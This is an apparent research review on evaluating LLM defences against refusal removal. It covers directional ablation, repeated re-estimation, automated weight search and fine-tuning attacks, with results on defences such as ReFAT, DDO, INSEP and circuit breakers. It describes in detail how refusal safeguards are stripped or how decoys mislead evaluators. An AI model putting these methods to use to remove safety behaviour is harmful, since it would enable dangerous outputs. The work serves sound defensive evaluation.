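Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of a bad gradient. Each has a rough equivalent for ablation.

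| Warning sign for image classifiers | Equivalent for ablation |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | One round of ablation removes more refusals than repeated re-estimation |
| An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with access | A direction from another model works better than the defended model's own |
| An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images | The model still refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones after the evaluator has removed nearly all directions |
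| Random changes succeed where the gradient failed | Random edits succeed where the estimated direction failed |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise success | Allowing more directions, more trials or larger side effects does not raise success |

Several published results show these signs. When Xie and colleagues attacked circuit breakers, a direction taken from the undefended model worked far better than one taken from the defended model. The defended model therefore probably seemed to resist its own direction because that direction was poorly estimated. Developers of a decoy can make this comparison even if attackers can't, because they still have the undefended model.

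The contradictory HarmBench results for TAR, in which five random edits beat the full set of 96, point to a problem in the measurement. Piras and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers did worse with seven directions than with five. An attacker allowed seven directions could have removed only the best five, so the search must have missed a better option. The result for five may be too low for the same reason.

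Some of the signs need adjusting for ablation, because ablation can damage a model. An image classifier always outputs some label, so an unlimited attack should eventually make every label wrong. A language model with all its directions removed produces the same output for every prompt, which is useless to an attacker. The evaluator should therefore check whether the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests converge, not whether the rate of harmful answers reaches 100%. Damage can also make a later round of re-estimation less successful than an earlier one, even when the estimate isn't spoiled, so the evaluator should report the most successful round.

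In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues expanded these warning signs into a longer checklist, but warned that a defence could pass every check and still be useless. One check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack does better. An evaluator who re-estimated ReFAT's direction three times and then doubled to six would still have missed the jump in the seventh round.

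Evaluators can also test the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a deliberately weak model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adapts the defended classifier to a new two-label problem in which adversarial examples are certain to exist, so an attack that doesn't find them is too weak. For ablation, an evaluator could train the defended model to show a harmless behaviour that depends on a known direction, then check whether the attack recovers that direction. The behaviour would have to occur on harmful prompts, because decoy neurons like DDO's add almost nothing on harmless prompts.

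### Where the analogy breaks down

Attackers in both fields rely on an estimate, but a gradient is more directly related to the attacker's goal than a difference in means is. A correct gradient shows how to raise the classifier's error, at least for a small step. The difference in means shows only how activations differ between two sets of prompts, not what the model would do if they changed. In the weapons, fraud and hacking example, the evaluator computes the average perfectly and removes it, yet the model still refuses. A failed ablation may therefore mean that the difference in means was the wrong thing to compute, even if nobody distorted it. A method that searches directly for directions whose removal produces compliance, as in the work on refusal cones, is closer to a gradient attack.

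Image research also sets a precise limit on what the attacker can do. Robustness is then the worst error over all permitted changes to an image, which is well defined even when nobody can compute it exactly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even the strongest attackers in the older work could read a model's weights but not change them. An attacker who could fine-tune the classifier could train it to be wrong.

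Researchers have no agreed equivalent for weight edits. The distance between the old and new weights is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect how much an edit changes the model's behaviour. Multiplying one layer's output by 100 and dividing by 100 in the next layer changes the weights greatly without affecting the model's answers, while DDO changes only a few neurons but greatly lowers attack success under standard ablation.

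Limits on side effects make more sense, since most people who strip refusals want a model that still works. Young sets such limits, as do Hossain and colleagues, but the choice of limit can determine the result, as it did when Young tested ARA on the larger Qwen models. A curve of refusals against permitted side effects would be more informative than a result at any one limit, and Carlini and colleagues recommend the same kind of curve for images. Even a curve wouldn't cover every attacker because, as Rando and colleagues note, someone who wants one piece of dangerous information doesn't need to preserve the model's other abilities.

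The scoring rules don't fully apply to abliteration either. An image attacker can alter each image differently, so Athalye and colleagues suggest counting the most successful attack on each image. Applied to abliteration, that rule overstates the attacker's success, as in the tests of TAR and SEAM.

An attack refutes a developer's claims about a defence only if those claims cover that sort of attack, as Carlini and colleagues insist. Muhamed and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning, so a successful fine-tuning attack on DDO would not contradict their claims. It would still count against any claim that DDO's ablation resistance is evidence of safety depth.

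### Could proofs replace tests?

Some image defences come with a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to a particular image can change the label the model gives it. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to tests where proofs are available, but note that they apply only to specific images and, as of 2019, only to small changes. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for language models, because nobody has formally defined a harmful answer or set limits on what an attacker may do.

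A certificate against a narrow class of edits is easier to imagine. In the weapons, fraud and hacking model, weapons prompts have activations (6, 0, 0), the other two kinds have their 6 in the second or third place, and the model refuses if any number reaches 3. Removing a direction r = (r₁, r₂, r₃) of length one changes the first number on weapons prompts to

6 − 6r₁² = 6(1 − r₁²)

This is below 3 only if r₁² is greater than ½. The same condition applies to r₂² for fraud and r₃² for hacking. Since the three squares add up to 1, at most one of them can exceed ½. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, ablation resistance is therefore at least 67% against the removal of any single direction.

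The proof was correct, but it covered only the removal of a single direction, and the guarantee fails when two are removed. Removing (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), each scaled to length one, moves every harmful prompt to (2, 2, 2), and the model answers them all. The overlap bound for DDO is similarly limited to one fixed estimate.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, offer a guarantee against fine-tuning. Their method, SpecDef, enlarges some of a model's weights and adds layers that cancel the effect, much like multiplying and then dividing by 100. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss becomes more sharply curved, so training needs smaller steps. Under favourable conditions, the minimum number of steps is

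k ≥ √(2LD² / ε) − 1

where L is the curvature, D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is the permitted error. Multiplying L by 100 therefore makes training take about ten times as many steps.

This guarantee holds only if the person fine-tuning the model doesn't try to get around the defence. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of similar methods. Slower training also shouldn't hinder ablation, which involves no training steps.

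Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want scientific progress should work on smaller, exactly defined problems. For ablation, such a problem might allow the attacker to remove at most k directions while changing the model's output on harmless prompts by no more than a fixed amount. A proof that a real model resists this attacker would cover every way of estimating those directions, including ways nobody has thought of yet. It would not cover an attacker who raises the refusal threshold instead.

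## What the cases have in common and what a sound test requires

No proof yet covers a real chat model, so testing is the only way to learn how deep its refusals go. The table groups the main defences by how they raise ablation resistance. The last two columns give the most damaging further test on record, which may be the developers' own, and what survived it.

| How it raises the score | Defence | What its developers optimised | Attack behind the headline score | Most damaging further test | What survived |
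|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the attack | ReFAT | Refusing with the refusal direction removed | Standard ablation, jailbreaks | Automated weight search | Almost nothing on Llama-3-8B |
| | DeepRefusal | Refusing from partly ablated states | Standard ablation, jailbreaks, prefilling | None known | Unknown |
| | ART | Making harmful answers unlikely under ablation | Ablation of one layer, prefilling | Fine-tuning | Nothing on Llama-3.1-8B |
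| | LAT | Behaving well despite changed activations | Jailbreaks | Automated weight search | Very little on Llama-3-8B |
| | TAR | Refusing after simulated fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning | A small reduction in harm, with much ability lost |
| Spreading refusal | Extended refusal | Longer refusals | Standard ablation | None known | Unknown |
| Misdirecting the estimate | DDO | A decoy that dominates the difference in means | Standard ablation | Repeated re-estimation | A delay of a few minutes on Llama-3-8B |
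| | Refusal aliases | Replacing the refusal signal with a random one | Standard ablation | Five attacks on seven models | Low harm on some models, often with damaged answers |
| | Bait-and-Recover | Distorting the activations an attacker measures | Automated weight search | None known | Unknown |
| Making activations inseparable | INSEP | Overlap between harmful and harmless activations | Four kinds of ablation, prefilling | Fine-tuning | Almost nothing on Llama-3.2-1B |
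| Damaging the output | Circuit breakers | Disrupting harmful answers | Jailbreaks, prefilling | Repeated re-estimation | Nothing on Llama-3-8B |

In nearly every row with a result, the defence did well against the attack its developers had in mind and much worse against another. DeepRefusal, extended refusal and Bait-and-Recover have no such failure on record, but none of the large comparisons included them.

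Narrow testing made the pattern hard to see. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on defences against ablation and found that each had tested its defence against at most one kind of ablation. Of the seven ablation attacks in the survey, only the one by Piras and colleagues had been tested on a defended model.

### Matching the mechanisms to Goodhart's law

Training against the attack is a causal failure. ReFAT raises the ablation-resistance score directly, and whatever connection the score had with safety depth in ordinary models doesn't carry over. INSEP is another example, because it shrinks the difference that the attack computes. Fine-tuning still removed refusals from the one small model its developers tried.

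Spreading refusal risks an extremal failure because the models with extended refusals scored far above the range of undefended models, and nobody has checked what such high scores mean. Damage to the model is extremal in a different way, because counting gibberish as refusal causes a large error only when the model is broken.

Decoys cause an adversarial failure. DDO uses them to mislead attackers, but evaluators who copy the attackers' method get the same wrong estimate.

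Regressional failure can occur with any mechanism, because it comes from selecting the versions that score highest. When Brugere and colleagues tuned five defences, they ranked the versions by a quick score that included only two attacks, then ran the full suite on the best three. The top-ranked circuit-breaker version had a composite score of only 0.476, while the third-ranked version reached 0.763. INSEP's top-ranked version scored 0.811, below its default. The quick score helped find useful versions, but its ranking of the best ones did little to predict their full-suite results.

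### The attacker and the budget

A test result needs to be reported with the attacker it assumes, because the same model can withstand one attacker and fail against another. In the DDO paper by Muhamed and colleagues, the attacker can read and edit the weights and knows about the defence, but has no copy of the original model and doesn't fine-tune. Brugere and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited computing time but no fine-tuning. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues instead limit how much ability the model can lose under attack. When they relaxed that limit from a tenth of the MMLU-Pro score to a fifth, harm scores rose further, especially for two small Qwen3 models.

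The budget also includes the number of re-estimation rounds, directions, search trials and training steps. ReFAT broke only in the seventh round, so a test that stopped earlier would have missed the failure. When the danger comes from an answer's content, evaluators should also state what the attacker already knows. *Fool's Gold* distinguishes attackers who can't verify an answer, those who can check details the model proposes, and those who can get correct details elsewhere.

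### How well one attack predicts another

No suite can include every attack, so evaluators need attacks that fail for different reasons. LAT's harm scores, averaged over eight base models, were 0.003 under prefilling and 0.043 under affine editing, but 0.436 under standard ablation and 0.506 under the automated weight search. Evaluators also cannot find the strongest attack on one model and use only that attack on others. Brugere and colleagues ranked the five attacks by strength on each base model. The rankings were fairly consistent across models for INSEP, LAT and circuit breakers, but agreed no better than chance for ART and refusal aliases.

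Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how well results from one attack generalize to others. They applied eight unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse, to hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each training run and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Each model faced eleven attacks. Five used only prompts, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it. The researchers measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

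The results fill a table with 65 rows and 11 columns, one column for each attack. If the attacks exploited eleven unrelated weaknesses, describing how a model responds to them would take about eleven numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation, and three combinations accounted for 89%. The first mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. A handful of well-chosen attacks may therefore give most of the information in a much larger suite, and ten variants of one attack add little. But the 89% is for variation across all the models, and the remaining 11% could include the effect of the one attack that breaks a particular model.

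Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The circuit-breaker method shows how large the gap can be. The researchers score unlearning by the hazardous knowledge removed, minus any loss of general ability, as a share of the most that a method could remove. The original model's accuracy was 0.70 and guessing gives about 0.25. Circuit breakers lowered accuracy to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, for a score of

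((0.70 − 0.26) − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

This was the highest score of the eight methods. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 0.28, which suggested the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66.

The eleven attacks did not include directional ablation, so the results do not show that fine-tuning sets an upper limit on ablation as well. When Kuo and colleagues ran ablation and fine-tuning on four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablation succeeded more often on three of them. The 65 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since they share one base model and mostly come from eight training runs.

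Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine models that other developers had fine-tuned, eight of them for refusal. Three combinations explained 96% of the variation, but this is less surprising because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways. Nine models were also too few to show whether tampering results predicted prompt-attack results.

### Fine-tuning as a curve

TamperBench is the closest thing to a standard test suite for tampering. Its most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples phrased as jailbreaks. Averaged across models, harm scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84.

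Consistently high scores show that tampering works, but they make it hard to compare defences. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. In the short test by Brugere and colleagues, every defence was within 0.07 of the undefended model after 100 steps of fine-tuning, and four of the seven were slightly worse than no defence. By contrast, worst-case scores under ablation and prefilling differed by as much as 0.83.

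Evaluators can include fine-tuning, which they left out before, by measuring harm after one step, a few steps, dozens and thousands, and plotting the curve. Two models that both end at a harm score of 0.8 differ greatly if one gets there in a single step and the other needs a thousand. The unlearning results suggest many curves would rise steeply. Che and colleagues never trained for more than 16 steps, and with six of the eight methods a single step restored over 25 percentage points of accuracy.

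TAR was the exception because only one of nine fine-tuning runs restored more than 10 points, but TAR had also left the model barely fluent. A curve that makes a model look durable should therefore be reported with a score for the model's ability. Each point on the curve should come from the most harmful of several runs, because a single badly configured run can make any model look durable.

A more basic gap in TamperBench is that none of its nine attacks is directional ablation. A model could in principle do well on the whole suite and still have its refusals removed by a public abliteration tool, so an evaluator needs to test directional ablation as well as the kinds of attack in TamperBench.

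### Fresh estimates and outside attackers

Evaluators should estimate directions on the exact weights that users will download, since DeepRefusal on Llama-2-7B looked perfect only when tested with the original model's direction. Small edits made after the defence can also change the results. Muhamed and colleagues added a repair to DDO that made it refuse fewer harmless questions. Attack success then fell from 1.8% to 1.0% under standard ablation but rose from 18.0% to 22.3% under the weight search. The rise only slightly exceeds the variation between random seeds, but an evaluator who tested only before the repair would have missed it.

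In *Fool's Gold*, the author derived a new attack on each defended model and checked that it removed refusals before looking at how well the defence worked. This order matters because someone who hopes for a good result could otherwise stop improving the attack as soon as the defence looks good. He also set the criteria for success in advance, and tested one model released only after he had fixed the training method and the test prompts.

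Attacks that weren't used to build the defence are even more informative when outsiders run them. In the unlearning study, researchers connected with the UK AI Security Institute ran attacks that their co-authors could not see. The results suggested that the public prompt attacks had made tampering tests look slightly more reliable than they were. Fine-tuning matched or beat the hidden attacks on 60 of the 65 models, compared with 64 for the public ones, and the correlations between tampering and prompt attacks were weaker.

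### Worst cases, damage, seeds and judges

A report should give both average and worst-case harm. Replacing the average with the worst case lowers INSEP's composite score by 7% and LAT's by 58%.

A test of knowledge alone won't detect a broken model. The LAT version of Yi-1.5-9B that got the lowest possible conversation score still scored 71.3% on MMLU, the same as the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues defend their reliance on MMLU-Pro by observing that when its score fell by at least a tenth, each of four other test scores also fell by at least a tenth in 79 to 89% of cases. That supports treating a fall as a sign of damage, but it doesn't show that a model with a steady score is undamaged.

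A sound test also needs more than one base model. Brugere and colleagues tested six published defences, and each looked reasonably useful on at least one base model, but three failed badly on another. Those three were LAT on Llama-3.2-1B, refusal aliases on Gemma-2-2B, and Booster, which produced a model that gave coherent responses only 10% of the time.

Training and attacking both involve chance, so evaluators should repeat both, as in the INSEP comparison. For refusal aliases on Qwen2.5-7B, the composite was 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197, so a developer who trained the model only once could have reported a much higher or lower value.

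Judges can fail differently on different defences. On responses from an INSEP model, a keyword count and a language-model judge disagreed in 54 of 497 cases. Reading these by hand showed that the language-model judge had labelled a harmful answer as a refusal in 37 of them. On ART the two disagreed in 180 of 500 cases, and the keyword count was usually wrong, because it counted 163 evasive replies as compliance. An evaluator who had checked either judge on one defence and trusted it on the other would have been misled. Using both judges and reading a sample of their disagreements by hand would have caught both problems.

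### Looking inside the model

Attack success alone isn't enough to determine why a model kept refusing. Three further checks help, and the table lists the results to expect from different mechanisms.

| Where refusal is | Remove the original model's direction | Remove more and more new directions | Fine-tune briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its old place, behind a decoy | Refusal ends | Refusal ends once the decoys are gone | Refusal ends |
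| In one new direction | Refusal continues | Refusal ends early | Refusal ends |
| In several independent signals | Refusal continues | Refusal falls gradually | Refusal may end, if the signals share a threshold |
| Nowhere, because the model is damaged | Poor answers to all prompts | Poor answers to all prompts | Depends on the damage |

Removing the original direction is the most direct way to expose a decoy. In three models with DDO, the direction an attacker would estimate was almost at right angles to the original one, so removing one should give very different results from removing the other. It is also useful to test adding the original direction to harmless prompts. If the model starts refusing them, later layers still respond to the old signal. But the test requires access to the undefended model, and it won't detect refusal that has moved to a new direction where it is just as easy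 to remove.

Removing more directions can reveal such a move. It can also expose a decoy, as it did with the single-reading version of DDO. A slow decline in refusal would suggest real redundancy, but removing many directions also damages a model. Evaluators should therefore remove the same number of random directions for comparison and measure the quality of harmless answers at each step. Even then, the check can miss refusal that depends on the spread of the activations, as it may in INSEP, because directions computed from averages don't capture that spread.

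If brief fine-tuning brings back harmful answers, the model still had most of what it needed to give them. This test doesn't depend on any theory of refusal, so it complements the other two checks well. But a failed attempt proves little, because a defence like SpecDef may only have slowed the training. A successful attempt doesn't show which part of the model changed, and the training examples may have taught the model something new.

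Classifiers that detect harmful prompts from the activations provide weaker evidence. On INSEP models, a linear classifier still had an AUC of 0.996 after six times as much training, but removing the direction such a classifier uses did not make the model comply.

### A scorecard for ReFAT

The published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct has undergone more of these tests than most models. The figures come from Muhamed and colleagues, except those for fine-tuning, which come from Hossain and colleagues and are probably for the same weights.

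| Measure | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain requests (%) | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, standard ablation (%) | 85.1 | 4.4 |
| Attack success, re-estimation, worst of eight rounds (%) | 73 | 60 |
| Attack success, automated weight search (%) | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| Harmless questions fully answered (%) | 94.8 | 60.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Conversation score before any attack (1 to 10) | 7.89 | 7.37 |
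| Worst harm score after fine-tuning (0 to 1) | 0.88 | Little or no improvement |

The composite score from the INSEP paper can combine most of these. The share of harmless questions answered has to stand in for useful behaviour here, because the other measures in the original formula are missing. For ReFAT under standard ablation this gives

(1 − 0.044) × 0.604 × (67.2 / 68.1) ≈ 0.57

| Harm used in the composite | Undefended | ReFAT |
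|---|---|---|
| Standard ablation only | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Average of the three weight and activation attacks | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Worst of the three | 0.11 | 0.09 |

ReFAT looks four times as good as no defence when tested with standard ablation alone, but slightly worse than no defence under the worst attack. The second difference is small enough that it could come from the random seed of the search. The re-estimation figures also come from one judge, while the others come from three.

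The scorecard still lacks a curve of harm against training steps, repeated training runs, and a test of whether the original refusal direction still controls the model. A developer could fairly claim that ReFAT stops standard ablation on this model and delays re-estimation, but would have to add that the weight search works about as well as before, and that the model no longer fully answers two in five harmless questions that look harmful.

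### When developers train to the suite

Developers can train for any protocol once it is published. The tuned versions of circuit breakers and Booster illustrate the risk, since both resisted an attack used in their tuning but failed against a related one. Adding the related attacks to the test suite would reveal this weakness, but the next developer could then tune against those too.

The obvious answer is to keep the attacks secret. The unlearning study shows that this can work, with one group building the defences and another holding attacks that the first can't see. But outsiders can't check a secret attack for bugs, and earlier cases show that a failed attack is easily mistaken for a strong defence. The evaluator could first confirm that each attack works on an undefended model and on a model with a known weakness, then publish the attack once it leaves the test suite.

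Rotating the attacks limits how long each one needs to stay secret, since developers can eventually work out an attack from their scores. Rotation also makes scores from different years hard to compare, so part of the suite should stay fixed. New prompts are easy to rotate in, but they protect only against developers who have trained on the old ones. A decoy that distorts the difference in means will do so on new prompts too. Only an attack that relies on a different assumption would expose it, and researchers can't count on having a new one each time the suite is rotated.

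Even a secret suite leaks information if developers can submit as often as they like. Young estimated that the result of one automated weight search varies by chance with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The highest of twenty random draws lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer submitted twenty equally good versions and reported the best, it would therefore look about 17 points better through luck (9.2 × 1.87). Allowing only one submission per release or running a fresh test on the winner would prevent this.

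Independent evaluators have less reason to want a defence to pass, but they need time, computing power and access. The ablation tests are feasible. Eight rounds of re-estimation and one weight search take up to 80 minutes on a single processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, so three attack seeds on each of three trained versions would take about 12 hours. Fine-tuning tests take far longer. Nine attacks with 40 configurations each make 360 runs per model, which would take 180 hours if each run and its scoring took half an hour. Even Hossain and colleagues cut back to one or two attacks with 30 configurations each for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

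Getting access to the models may be the harder problem. Brugere and colleagues released neither their defended models nor their attacked ones, to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders who want to test INSEP must therefore retrain it, and the conflicting results for ReFAT show how much a rebuilt defence can differ from the original. A developer could instead give an evaluator private access to the final weights and to the undefended model, which is needed for the check on the original refusal direction. The evaluator would then have to protect a model without safeguards as carefully as the developer does.

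A developer who pays for such tests and chooses the evaluator can choose a lenient one. A hosting site or public body could assign evaluators instead and require them to publish failures along with passes. Small developers might not be able to afford the full protocol, so it would make sense to run the cheap ablation tests on every model and reserve the long fine-tuning runs for models with knowledge that people could use to do serious harm.
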